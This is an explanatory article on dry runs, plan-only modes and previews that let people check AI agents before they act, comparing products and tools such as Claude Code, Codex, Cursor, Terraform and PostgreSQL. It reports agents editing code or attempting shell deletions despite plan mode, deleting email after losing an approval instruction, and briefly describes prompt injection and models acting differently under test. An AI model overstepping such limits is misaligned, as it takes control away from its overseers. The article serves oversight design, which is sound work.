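# Dry runs and plan-only modes for AI agents

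## What is a dry run for an AI agent?

A dry run reports the expected effects of an action without carrying it out. Programmers have long used dry runs for commands that copy, delete or rebuild files, and now also use them for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. Its tools may let it delete files, change databases or send messages. In a related practice, the plan-only mode, an agent may investigate and propose changes but may not make them until someone approves. Both give a person the chance to stop a mistake before it takes effect.

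### How an agent acts

The word "agent" had no settled meaning in computing for decades. After gathering 211 definitions on Twitter, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defined an agent in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Trustworthy agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, instead emphasizes that the model decides for itself how to reach the goal, whereas an ordinary program follows a fixed script.

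*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for a single action, such as running a command, editing a file or querying a service. If it returns a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message, which may take hundreds of calls.

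In Anthropic's example, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category, and files the claim. The expense system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model receives that result but doesn't have the cap figure, so it checks with the employee whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again, a step nobody wrote in advance.

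The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs its tool calls and can block them. For example, an expenses harness might block any claim that the employee has not confirmed. Definitions of "harness" vary a little. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails that a model works under, while *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) uses it for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions and produces effects outside itself. On any of these definitions, a tool call is only a request until the harness executes it, and every method of checking an agent before it acts uses the interval between request and execution.

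A side effect is any change that an action makes outside the agent's own conversation. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight. That message is part of the conversation, and the side effect is the reservation in the database, if one exists.

An irreversible action is one that nobody can fully undo with reasonable effort or expense. Sending an email to the wrong person is a common example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a copy of each file before editing it so that a user can undo the edits, but no such copy exists for actions on remote databases, services and deployed software, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

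An action's blast radius is everything it would change or damage if it went wrong. Deleting a photo from one phone has a small blast radius. Deleting it from an album that a whole family shares has a larger one, though the two buttons may look alike. Agents also mistake a large blast radius for a small one. One cause of dangerous actions listed in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is an agent's honest mistake of assuming that a shared resource exists only for testing.

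Finally, in a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. An agent searching an inbox might open an email containing an order to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might comply.

### Dry runs before agents

The phrase "dry run" comes from firefighting. The etymology site Wordorigins.org, in *dry run* (2023), traces it to American hose races of the 1880s. The *Watertown Herald*, a New York newspaper, published the rules for one in June 1887. Each team ran with a hose cart, laid 300 feet of hose from a hydrant and screwed on the pipe, without using any water. By the Second World War, the phrase was US Army slang for firing practice without ammunition and for rehearsals generally.

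Programmers could do dry runs by 1978, under another name. *Make* (Feldman, 1978) presented a Bell Labs program that keeps other programs up to date. A programmer lists which files depend on which, and `make` works out what to rebuild after a change. In Feldman's example, a program consists of three source files, two of which share a file of declarations. If someone edits the shared file, `make` recompiles only those two and reassembles the program. With the option `-n`, which Feldman labelled "No execute mode", it prints those three commands without running them. Feldman recommended the option for finding out what `make` would do without spending the time to do it, so the original benefit was convenience as much as safety. The version of `make` from the free-software project GNU accepts the same option under the names `--just-print`, `--recon` and `--dry-run`.

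Safety is a prominent reason to use a dry run with `rsync`, a program that copies files. Its `--delete` option removes every file at the destination that has no counterpart at the source. This keeps a backup tidy, but if someone names the wrong folder, it can delete files they need. The manual, *rsync(1)*, calls the option dangerous if used incorrectly and recommends first running the command with `--dry-run` to see which files it would delete.

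`make -n` prints commands, and the reader has to work out what each would do, while `rsync --dry-run`, with its option for itemising changes, lists the effects file by file. Rsync's developers consider it a bug if that list differs from the one in a real run, unless the cause is a system failure or deliberate trickery. Not every dry run has such a strong guarantee, and the GNU manual explains that even `make -n` executes certain marked lines. But both programs show that a good preview needs to be computed mechanically from the same inputs that the real action will use.

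### What changes when a model makes the proposal

Someone who runs `make -n` is checking rules that a person wrote. The program applies those rules the same way each time, so a second run prints the same commands if the files haven't changed. An agent receives a goal and chooses the steps, so the person reading a preview is judging both how the agent interpreted the request and what its steps would do.

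That interpretation can be wrong in ordinary ways. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A dry run would have correctly reported that one job was about to stop, but it could not have determined whether that was the job the user meant. The user could have told at a glance if the preview had given the job's name and owner.

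The agent may also choose different steps in the real run, because a language model normally picks each piece of its output at random from the likely continuations. A dry run is therefore good evidence of what a fixed command will do, but weaker evidence of what an agent will do on a whole task, since one run is a small sample of how the agent tends to behave.

Dry runs are also difficult because an agent chooses each step based on the previous result, and a rehearsal that withholds real effects may withhold real results too. The agent with the hotel receipt learned of the cap only because it tried to file the claim. If it had written a plan beforehand, it could only have guessed that it would need to fetch the policy. The later steps of any agent's plan are similarly forecasts about a situation the agent has not reached yet.

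### Four ways to check one request

People use "dry run" loosely for several practices that show the reviewer different things. The request "clean up old branches" can illustrate the differences. In git, the system most programmers use to track versions, a branch is a separate line of work on a project. Local branches are on a developer's own machine, and remote branches are on a server the whole team shares.

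The request comes from another incident in Anthropic's log. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible, and it often would be, though a colleague who still had a copy of a branch could restore it. Suppose the pattern matched fourteen branches on the server.

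In a plan-only mode, the agent first lists the branches, reads their histories and proposes to delete every branch without activity for six months, on this machine and on the server. The developer reads the plan and decides whether the approach is right, perhaps without seeing the name of any branch. The developer can spot the mistake if the plan includes the words "and on the server". According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer using Claude Code can then edit the plan, send it back for more work, or approve it. After approving it, the developer can review each edit or have a second model allow or block each proposed action. Other products have similar modes. *Plan Mode* in AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, rejects all but a few kinds of tool call until a person confirms that planning is over.

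A dry run of the exact command lists the branches by name. With the `--dry-run` option, the git command that deletes branches on a server prints a line for each branch it would remove, without removing any. The developer can then check whether the fourteen branches listed are the right ones. A branch with a colleague's initials, or the number of a release that customers still use, is easy to spot in the list but would not show up in a sentence about "old branches". However, the list doesn't include the agent's reasons for deleting these branches or what it will do next.

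An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow one tool call. The developer sees the command as the agent wrote it, including the pattern, and allows or refuses it. The deletion may come up fourth or fifth, after several prompts for harmless steps. Unless the command lists the branches, the developer has to work out which ones the pattern would match. Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network use. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Many of those requests were no doubt fine, but Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up. Claude Code sessions used to start in Manual mode, but interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, where the automatic reviewer does the checking.

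A sandbox runs the action in an isolated environment where it cannot reach anything real. The agent might get a copy of the project but no password for the team's server. The developer decides beforehand what to put inside, then checks which branches are gone and decides whether to repeat the clean-up on the original. Nobody has to predict the effects, because the developer can see them on the copy. For this request, however, the dangerous part was the deletion on the server, which needs the connection that the sandbox cuts off, so the command fails unless someone builds a stand-in server. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes isolation, which determines what an action can reach once it runs, from permission modes, which determine whether Claude asks before acting.

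A team can combine these methods. A developer could approve a plan, read a dry run of the one command that touches the server, and keep the agent in a sandbox for everything else. The model writes the plan, so the plan will repeat any misunderstanding the model has. If the agent mistakes the fourteen branches for local ones, its plan will describe a local clean-up and still read well. Git computes the dry run's list from the command and the state of the server, so the list will show fourteen remote branches even if the model has made that mistake.

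### Two claims for checking first

Two claims support these practices. One is that checking first catches errors with little effort. Reading the names of fourteen branches takes a minute, while reconstructing the branches could take days, if it is possible at all. Anthropic similarly argues that a single review at the start, in its plan mode, replaces dozens of prompts that users tune out and focuses them on the overall strategy, where the company finds they most want to exercise judgement. AgentScope says its own mode has led to noticeably fewer long tasks in which an agent improvises and breaks something. Checking first works only if the preview matches what the action will do, the reviewer reads it with some care, and the error is visible in it.

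The other claim is that a record of good plans justifies more autonomy. A team that has watched an agent propose two hundred sensible clean-ups will want to let it carry out the next one without asking, and then perhaps move it on to databases. This is staged autonomy, in which an agent is allowed to do more without approval, step by step, as evidence accumulates. This claim needs stronger evidence than the first. Two hundred good plans justify more autonomy only if the agent does what its plans describe and the next task resembles the earlier ones. The inference from past approvals can easily go wrong. Anthropic's automatic reviewer wrongly allowed some actions that it had recognised as dangerous, because the user had approved something similar before.

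## How does a plan-only mode keep an agent from acting?

A plan-only mode can keep an agent from acting with an instruction, enforcement, or both. An instruction is text the harness adds to the conversation to ask the model not to change anything. With enforcement, the harness refuses tool calls that would make a change. The two look similar on screen because the agent reads files, asks questions and presents a plan in either case. They differ only if the model attempts a change anyway, which an instruction alone can't block.

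### One planning session

Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* describes a small programming job done with GitHub Copilot, a coding agent in the VS Code editor. A developer wants a service to return its list of products one page at a time. The developer types `/plan`, then the request and its constraints, including that programs already using the service must keep working. In Claude Code and in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, Shift+Tab also turns on plan-only mode.

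According to Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode*, a training page on the older of Copilot's two planners, the agent then scans the project's file tree, opens the relevant files and looks for a file of standing instructions that shapes every plan in that project. It asks the developer about choices that remain open, such as how to divide the list. Microsoft advises developers to read the plan with extra care if the agent asks no questions about a complex, vague request, because it has filled the gaps with assumptions.

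The plan is usually a text file. Microsoft's example plan is to add optional page settings, preserve the response that existing programs receive, and include tests for invalid settings and empty results. OpenAI asks Codex for much more detail. Its *plan prompt (#9975)*, from January 2026, requires exact file paths, function names and test commands, so that whoever carries out the plan has no decisions left to make.

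Copilot presents the finished plan on a card. The developer can edit the plan or comment on parts of it, but can't approve it until they have sent or cleared those comments. The developer can then start the work, approve the plan without starting, reject it, or choose "Autopilot", in which the agent keeps going by itself. Microsoft warns that approving a plan and approving tool actions are separate decisions. The plan describes what the agent will try to do, while the session's permission settings determine which actions still need someone's confirmation.

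### Instruction and enforcement

A developer can also write "Do not change project files" in the request instead of using a plan-only mode. Microsoft notes that this guides the agent's behaviour but does not change the session's permissions. Some plan-only modes have done little more than add such an instruction to the request automatically.

In December 2025, the programmer Armin Ronacher concluded in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?* that the mode relied mostly on prompting. Entering it added a short prompt that forbade edits and the use of any tool that wasn't read-only, and reminders followed at intervals. Ronacher could find no other enforcement. The editing tool was still available, although Ronacher had assumed the tools would become read-only, and the model seemed to use it to write the plan, an ordinary text file in Claude's own folder.

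That inspection can't establish whether the harness would have blocked an edit. A harness can refuse a call to a tool that the model can still see, and Ronacher describes reading the prompts and tools, but not testing whether a forbidden edit would go through. Ronacher also habitually ran Claude Code with all permissions granted, a setup in which plan mode can still fail to block actions today.

In plan mode, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, according to Anthropic's late-2026 documentation. For developers who build their own agents on the same software, Anthropic specifies that project edits still need approval during planning, even if a saved rule would normally allow them. If the agent starts a second agent to handle part of the job, the second agent is also in plan mode, so delegating the work doesn't avoid the review.

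The exception is a setting that bypasses permissions, letting Claude Code run nearly every tool call without asking. In an interactive terminal session where this setting is available, even if it is off, the harness does not enforce plan mode. The model still receives the instruction to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit, the edit goes through. One startup option makes the setting available by adding it to the modes a user can switch to, without turning it on.

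In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, an early 2026 thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that the agent changed the code when asked to change a plan. (Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026 and kept its harness, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Cursor replied that this was a known issue with several models, and that a model is more likely to lose the constraint in a long conversation. It suggested starting a new chat and wording requests more carefully, but the user tried both without success.

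Another user, in *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, described an agent that was reminded not to make edits and just afterward tried to delete twelve lines from a deployed file with a shell command. The command failed because it needed an administrator's password. In a third thread, *GPT-5.3 Codex Spark jumps over Plan mode*, Cursor suggested adding a file with another written instruction as a workaround, but admitted that this did not fix the root cause. These individual complaints don't show how often the mode fails, but Cursor confirmed that the problem exists.

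Limits stated in chat are especially unreliable in long conversations, because the harness may shorten the older part to make room. Anthropic warns that this can remove a limit the user set, and recommends a rule in the harness for anything that needs a hard guarantee. In one case, an agent deleted email from a user's inbox after losing an instruction to wait for approval.

Arya_Bhatt talked Cursor's agent into writing files during planning, then asked Cursor, in *Better access management when agent in different mode*, to enforce the restriction in software. The reply was that plan mode should now edit only Markdown files, the plain-text format in which agents write plans. That is an improvement, but some Markdown files hold standing instructions, as Copilot's does, and an agent that could rewrite such a file could change how later sessions behave. Cursor's own guide, *Plan Mode*, covers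 the questions, the research and the editable plan but doesn't specify what the software blocks.

Codex separates the two controls more clearly. Its January 2026 planning prompt instructs the model to stay in plan mode whatever the user's tone, and to treat "do it" as a request to plan how to do it. For enforcement, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends switching to a read-only mode with a different command, `/permissions`. Codex then runs commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. A forbidden write fails whichever program attempts it, so the harness doesn't need to recognise the command beforehand. However, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the read-only profile as covering commands on the user's own machine, so a request that a connected tool sends to an outside service needs a separate check.

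### What other products block

Most other products enforce the mode by limiting the agent's tools, but they set the limits in different places. The table compares four of them, based on Google's *Plan Mode*, Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, Continue's *What is Plan mode?* and AWS's *Planning agent*. Snowflake sells a cloud database, Continue is a coding assistant, and Kiro is Amazon's coding agent. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside services through programs called MCP servers.

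| Product | Editing files | Shell commands | Databases and outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Only Markdown files in the plans folder | None, unless the user adds a rule | MCP tools marked read-only, by default after confirmation |
| Snowflake CoCo Desktop | None, apart from the saved plan | Read-only commands, such as `ls` and `git log` | Read-only database queries |
| Continue | None | None | All MCP tools |
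| Kiro | None | Read-only commands | No MCP tools |

Continue's plan mode stops the agent from editing project files, even to fix a typo, but leaves connected MCP tools available. If one of those tools can close customer tickets or post to a team's chat, the agent can use it while planning. Kiro avoids this problem by blocking all MCP tools, so its planner also can't use them to look up a ticket or a database's structure.

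Gemini CLI's harness has a policy engine, a set of rules that allow or refuse each tool call. Some rules apply only in certain modes. An approval that a user saves while editing doesn't carry over into planning. But a handwritten rule that names no mode applies in every mode, so any command it allows is also allowed during planning.

Copilot's older planner also works from a list of tools. Classmethod's *計画→実行のVS Code Planエージェント。カスタムエージェントの参照実装としても使えます*, a Japanese developer's guide, shows that the planner's definition includes search tools but not the editing tool, and contains an instruction never to consider starting the implementation. Microsoft lets users add tools to this planner but warns that these can give it more than read-only access.

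### How a harness decides that a call is read-only

An editing tool changes files by definition, so a harness can block it by name. Shell commands are much harder to sort, and an agent needs some of them to investigate a project. During planning, Claude Code normally passes them to its automatic reviewer. If that reviewer is unavailable or the user has turned it off for planning, Claude Code runs commands from a built-in read-only set and asks the user about any others. In terminal sessions that allow bypassing checks, commands run with almost none.

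In agents built on Claude Code, a command that matches a saved allow rule can run without going to the reviewer, although the same kind of rule can't let an edit through. If a developer once allowed a script that rewrites files, the agent may be able to run it while planning.

Lists of safe commands can also let through commands that change files. Snowflake includes `find` among its read-only commands. `find` usually just searches for files, but it can also run another command on each file it finds. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a search for temporary files would start deleting from the root of the file system. A harness therefore has to check a command's options as well as its name. Codex does some of this in its stricter approval setting, where it runs known-safe read operations automatically but asks about Git commands with options that redirect output or override the configuration.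 For instance, `git diff` normally prints the differences between versions, but with `--output` it writes them to a file and can overwrite what was there.

For outside services, the harness often relies on a label. An MCP server can annotate each tool with hints, including `readOnlyHint` for a tool that changes nothing and `destructiveHint` for one that may destroy something. *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that runs a tool without asking if its server has marked it read-only. Codex does not check whether the label is accurate, so a malicious or buggy server could mark a deletion tool as read-only.

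The label also covers a whole tool, although the risk depends on the individual call. If a server offers one tool that runs any database query, the same label applies to a query that counts customers and one that deletes their records. The safe label is "not read-only", but it would make the agent ask before counting customers, which gives the server's developer a reason to label the tool "read-only" instead.

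Products give these labels different weight. If a tool is labeled both read-only and destructive, Codex follows the destructive label and asks for approval. Gemini CLI asks for approval of read-only MCP tools by default, but Google's guide includes a sample rule that approves every tool labeled read-only, from any server. Copying that rule lets whoever wrote each connected server decide which of its tools run without approval. It is safer to give the agent a read-only database account, because the database then rejects deletions however the tool is labeled.

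### Reading can have side effects

Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) promised in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* that one extension could use plan mode to do its research "with zero risk". Blocking every edit would not eliminate risk, because some actions that gather information also have effects.

Opening a web page sends a request to someone else's server, and the address can carry information. If an agent has read a password and then follows a prompt injection to open an address containing it, the password leaks without any file changing. Gemini CLI asks for confirmation before fetching a page. Codex's web search uses stored results by default. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection from live pages, but still advises treating the results as untrusted.

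Running a project's tests is another borderline case. OpenAI's planning prompt permits tests and builds that write temporary files, as long as they don't change files tracked by Git. This is sensible for most projects, because the agent can plan better if it knows which tests already fail. But tests can contain any code, so if one of them empties a shared test database, the agent can empty that database during planning without changing any tracked file.

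A `SELECT` query normally retrieves data, but in the PostgreSQL database it can also call a function that changes data. Even a query that changes nothing can slow down a busy system or incur charges.

### What approving a plan allows

Approving a plan often also moves the session into a mode with fewer checks. In Claude Code, the first choice on the approval prompt is normally to continue in auto mode. If auto mode isn't available, that choice accepts edits automatically instead. If the user started the session with permission bypassing enabled, it switches to bypassing permissions with no further prompts.

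Shift+Tab usually exits plan mode, but pressing it while the approval prompt is open approves the plan. Anthropic tells users who want to exit without approving to press Esc first.

The new permissions generally cover whole kinds of action, including many that aren't in the plan. When Claude Code accepts edits automatically, it also allows common commands that move or delete files inside the project folder. A developer who approves a plan to edit three files in this mode also lets the agent delete most of the others without asking. Snowflake's Build button returns the agent to a mode where it has full shell access and can run every kind of database statement, including those that delete data, even if the plan was only to add a report.

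Gemini CLI lets the user accept edits automatically or manually. By default, it uses a stronger model to write the plan and a faster one to carry it out. If the user saves a permission during planning, it applies in all modes afterwards, because Google treats saving it as a deliberate sign of general trust.

When a script runs Gemini CLI unattended, the harness approves the plan without a person and switches to "YOLO mode", which approves tool calls automatically too. Google's sample command starts the agent in plan mode and asks it to analyse usage data and "suggest improvements". Under the documented behaviour, the agent may go on to make those improvements, although the prompt could easily be read as a request for a report. Anyone who wants only the plan from an unattended run needs to block the later changes separately.

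Copilot lets developers approve a plan without executing it, so they can check the session's permissions before starting the work.

### Checking whether a mode is enforced

A team can answer most of these questions by trying a product on a disposable project:

- If the agent attempts to create a file during planning, does the harness return an error? A model that declines in its own words has only followed an instruction.
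- Does the harness also stop the change when the agent tries it through a shell command, a second agent or an outside service?
- Does the block survive the team's real settings, including saved allow rules, bypass options and unattended runs?
- Who decided which tools are read-only? A label from an unfamiliar server is only that server's claim.
- What can the agent still write? One plan file is a much smaller opening than every Markdown file in the project.
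- Would the block still work if the model had lost every message about plan mode? If it would, the mode is enforced.

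## How closely does a preview match what will happen?

When a harness stops an agent from acting, a reviewer has to judge the action from a preview. The preview's accuracy depends mainly on how it was produced. A model can write a plan without inspecting the system the plan would change, but a trial deletion in a database has to find the actual rows. The table ranks five kinds of preview from the weakest evidence about an action's effects to the strongest.

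| Preview | What it reveals | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose plan | The agent's approach and reasons | Whatever the model misunderstood, and usually the individual items | A few minutes' reading |
| Outcome predicted by a language model | Possible consequences that the command doesn't mention | Facts the model can't see, such as the number of rows | At least one more model call per action |
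| Exact commands | What the harness will run | What the commands will match or set off | A reader who knows the command language |
| Change list computed by the target system | The items affected, as they are now | Effects outside that system, and anything that changes later | Support from the system, and often permission to do the real thing |
| Real run on a copy | Actual effects, including unexpected ones | Differences between the copy and the original | Building, refreshing and protecting the copy |

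This ranking is approximate. Exact commands rank above a prediction, even though they don't show effects, because what they do show is certain. A month-old copy of the system can be a worse guide than a list computed today from the live one. An agent can depart from its prose plan, but the plan is often the only preview that explains why the agent wants to act. A reviewer still needs it to check that the agent understood the request.

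### Lists computed by the target system

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, creates and changes servers, networks and databases to match a written description called a configuration. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform computes a preview in three steps. It reads the current state of the objects it manages and updates its record of them, compares that record with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match.

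A preview can reveal that a small edit has a large effect. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the learner changes where one setting gets its value. The plan shows that Terraform can't update the object in place and will destroy and recreate it, with the summary "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". The object in the tutorial is only a randomly generated name, but if an agent made a similar one-line edit to a database's settings, the plan would flag the replacement in the same way. A reviewer who saw only the edit could easily miss that the data would be deleted.

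Some values in a plan are unavoidably blank. The tutorial's plan for a new server can't include its identifier or the zone it will run in, because the cloud provider assigns them when it creates the server. Terraform marks such values "(known after apply)". Other gaps come from the options the agent chose. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips the check of the real objects. This is faster, but HashiCorp warns that it can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan. With `-target`, Terraform plans for only some of the objects. The reviewer should therefore see both the plan and the command that produced it.

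By default, `terraform plan` produces a speculative plan, which describes changes without committing to make them. The `-out` option also saves the plan to a file. If someone later passes that file to `terraform apply`, Terraform makes only the changes in the file and doesn't ask for confirmation, so approval has to come first. The file can also contain passwords in readable form, even when the screen hides them behind "(sensitive value)", as it does in the tutorial. A harness that sends the whole file to an automatic reviewer therefore also sends any passwords in it.

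Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, has two dry runs that differ greatly in accuracy. Normally, a user describes an object, such as a program to run, and the `kubectl` command sends the description to the cluster's API server. With `--dry-run=client`, `kubectl` only prints what it would send, according to the feature's design document, *KEP-576* (2018). With `--dry-run=server`, `kubectl` sends the request, and the server processes it as usual but doesn't save the result.

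The server often alters a request by filling in missing settings and merging the change into the existing object. It also passes the request through admission controllers, which can modify or reject it. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that a client-side dry run misses all of this. If an agent tries to create an object that already exists, a server-side dry run returns an error, while a client-side one can print a description of the object without an error. `kubectl diff` is the most convenient form for reviewers because it shows only the differences between the live object and the result of a server-side dry run.

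Even a server-side dry run checks only the request, not its effects. According to Knative, a system for running web services on Kubernetes, no programs start during a dry run and the cluster contacts no external systems. A request to run a program that nobody has published could therefore pass. A dry run also doesn't test the clean-up that may be part of a deletion. In a real deletion, Kubernetes may first mark the object so that other software can clean up, but a dry run ends before that clean-up starts.

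A rehearsal of several steps can also fail where the real run would succeed. `kubectl` sends a separate request for each object. If an agent rehearses creating a namespace (a named area of the cluster) and then creating a program inside it, the server rejects the program because the rehearsal didn't save the namespace.

Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so a team can't give an agent a Kubernetes account that allows only dry runs. The harness has to check that every request includes the dry-run option.

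PostgreSQL has no dry-run option for deleting rows, but a transaction can serve as one. A transaction groups statements so that they all take effect or none do. The harness sends `BEGIN`, runs the deletion, inspects the result and sends `ROLLBACK`, which restores the rows. Other users never see them missing. Because the database performs the deletion on live data, the preview includes the effects of triggers, which are actions that the database runs automatically when rows change. PostgreSQL's *DELETE* notes that a trigger can protect some rows that match the condition, so counting the matching rows beforehand could overstate the number that will be deleted.

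Rehearsing a deletion inside a transaction and then rolling it back has its own risks. Until the rollback, anyone else who tries to change one of the affected rows has to wait. The agent's database account also needs permission to delete, and sending `COMMIT` instead of `ROLLBACK` would make the deletion permanent. The harness, rather than the model, should therefore open and close the transaction.

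### Dry runs that act

A harness might reasonably treat any command with a dry-run option as safe. Several well-known ones can still change things.

A preview with `make -n` can make real changes, because GNU's version still runs any line that starts with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)`, as well as the commands that update certain build instruction files. The `$(MAKE)` exception exists because large projects often run `make` again inside a subfolder, and the inner `make` has to run to print its own commands. However, the outer `make` executes the whole line. If the line is `$(MAKE) package && ./upload.sh`, the inner `make` prints its commands, builds nothing and reports success, and then the upload script runs for real.

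Terraform can run an arbitrary program while it makes a plan. HashiCorp's *External Data Source* describes a feature that gets a value for the configuration by running a program, such as a Python script. Terraform runs the script each time it refreshes its information, which it normally does before planning. The script is supposed to have no observable side effects, but Terraform doesn't prevent them. The script also receives Terraform's environment variables, which often include cloud passwords.

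Postponing the script would leave its results out of the preview. Terraform already postpones it when a data source needs a value that won't exist until the changes are made, and the plan then shows the results as unknown, according to HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data*. In every other case, Terraform runs the script early, which is riskier but makes the plan more complete.

The risk is greatest with code from strangers. Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform for teams, by default makes a plan whenever someone proposes a change to the configuration. Atlantis' *Security* warns that requiring approval for `terraform apply` is not enough, because malicious code can steal passwords during the plan. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform security model* treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to write from a security perspective. An agent could run a stranger's code just by previewing the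 proposed change. Atlantis' *Security* suggests checking the proposal for forbidden components before planning, or blocking the planning server's access to the public internet.

Kubernetes is stricter and rejects a dry run if a relevant admission webhook hasn't been declared free of side effects during dry runs. These webhooks are outside programs that the server calls about a request as part of admission control. Rejection is a sensible default, but the declaration, like the read-only label on an MCP tool, is only as reliable as whoever wrote it.

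A database rollback doesn't undo everything either. PostgreSQL often numbers new rows with a counter called a sequence. If a transaction takes a number and then rolls back, PostgreSQL doesn't reuse the number, because doing so would make other transactions wait for theirs. If an agent rehearses creating 50 invoices numbered this way, the next real invoice number will be 50 higher than it would have been. Such a gap is harmless in most tables, but a company's accountants might have to explain the missing invoice numbers. A rollback also can't recall a message that a trigger has sent to an outside service.

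### Outcomes predicted by a language model

Many systems have no dry run. For these, a language model can predict what an action would do. Researchers first used such predictions to test agents. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to imitate the responses of tools such as email and banking services. This let them look for dangerous behaviour in agents without building the tools or putting real ones at risk. Human evaluators judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would be real-world failures. That is good enough to find problems worth investigating, but a reviewer can't use the figure to estimate how likely a prediction about a particular deletion is to be right.

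The programming tutorial *Dry-Run* uses predictions to decide whether an agent may act. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, proposes a command. In a separate call, it predicts what the command will do, how many items it will affect, and how irreversible the effects will be on a scale of 1 to 5. A fixed rule blocks anything rated 4 or 5, and the model reviews the rest.

One of the tutorial's three tasks was to delete every user who had signed up more than 30 days earlier. The model had no database to consult, so it guessed that the command would delete "approximately 1000 rows". In an established service, the command would delete nearly all the users.

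The ratings were also poor. The model rated an email to 50 customers 1 and the addition of one line to a notes file 2, although the line is easy to remove and the emails can't be unsent. In a further test, it rated a marketing email to 50,000 subscribers only 2, so the fixed rule didn't apply even with the threshold lowered to 3. The model's review stopped both emails, but it also stopped the harmless edit to the notes because of a supposed risk of overwriting them. Since it stopped all three actions, the review was not much help in telling good actions from bad ones.

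Three tasks with an old model are weak evidence of how accurate predictions are now, and current models would probably rate the emails more accurately. The invented row count is a more lasting problem, because no model can work out from a command how many rows are in a database it hasn't seen. The model has to query the database, and at that point the harness might as well have the database compute the preview.

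Predictions are more useful for effects that no computer system can calculate. For example, a model might predict that a maintenance notice sent late on a Friday will prompt questions when nobody is there to answer them. The reviewer can consider that possibility without relying on a numerical estimate.

### Running the action on a copy

A run on a copy can reveal effects that nobody thought to look for. Suppose an agent plans to rename a database column. Testing the change in a transaction would show that the renaming works. On a copy of the whole system, the team could also run the nightly billing report and find that it fails because it still uses the old name.

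A test on a copy is accurate only to the extent that the copy matches the real system. A change that takes a second on a thousand rows might lock a table of fifty million rows for many minutes. A copy made last week lacks this week's new customers, and a copy with its personal data removed may also lack the unusual records that cause problems. Some models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

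A very faithful copy can be dangerous because it may contain real email addresses and the password for the real payment service. The team has to replace or disconnect these before the agent starts, and each change makes the copy a little less like the original.

### Deleting 312 test accounts

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove old test accounts from its PostgreSQL database. The agent finds the accounts whose email addresses end in the company's testing domain and proposes a plan to "delete 312 test accounts". The harness does a dry run of the command in a transaction, and the database returns `DELETE 312`, which matches the plan.

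Before rolling back, the harness also compares the number of rows in each table before and after the deletion.

| Table | Before | After | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 58,204 | 57,892 | 312 |
| Orders | 96,310 | 91,440 | 4,870 |

The command doesn't include orders, but the database has a cascade, a rule that deletes an account's orders along with the account. The report of 312 rows was correct but left out about 94% of what the command deleted.

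PostgreSQL leaves cascaded deletions out of its row count by design. In the mailing-list thread *psql reports back wrong number of affected rows*, Moller described deleting one row, which deleted five others through a cascade, and asked why the database reported one deletion instead of six. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, replied that cascades don't affect the count. The `RETURNING` option, which lists deleted rows, also omits those deleted by a cascade. In *BUG #14421*, a user who expected it to list six rows got one and was told that the expectation was wrong.

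When the harness compares table counts on a busy system, customers may place orders between the two counts, so it should use a transaction setting such as `REPEATABLE READ`, which hides changes that other people make in the meantime. It should also count every table that a cascade could reach, since deleting an order may delete its payment records. Even then, the counts won't reveal every change, because some databases have a rule that keeps the orders but erases their link to the account, which leaves the totals unchanged.

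The reviewer now has a reason to look at the orders. An average of nearly 16 per account might mean that automated tests placed them, or that staff have been using "test" accounts for real sales. Suppose the reviewer checks, finds that the orders are all fake, and approves the deletion.

By then an hour has passed, and nine more accounts match the condition, perhaps because the sales team has just created them for a customer's trial. The agent runs the exact command that the reviewer approved and deletes 321 accounts. A harness that compared the approved command with the executed one would find no difference, because only the data changed.

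Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can occur whenever someone approves a condition, such as "all inactive users" or "every file in this folder", and the computer re-evaluates what the condition covers when it acts.

### Approving a fixed list

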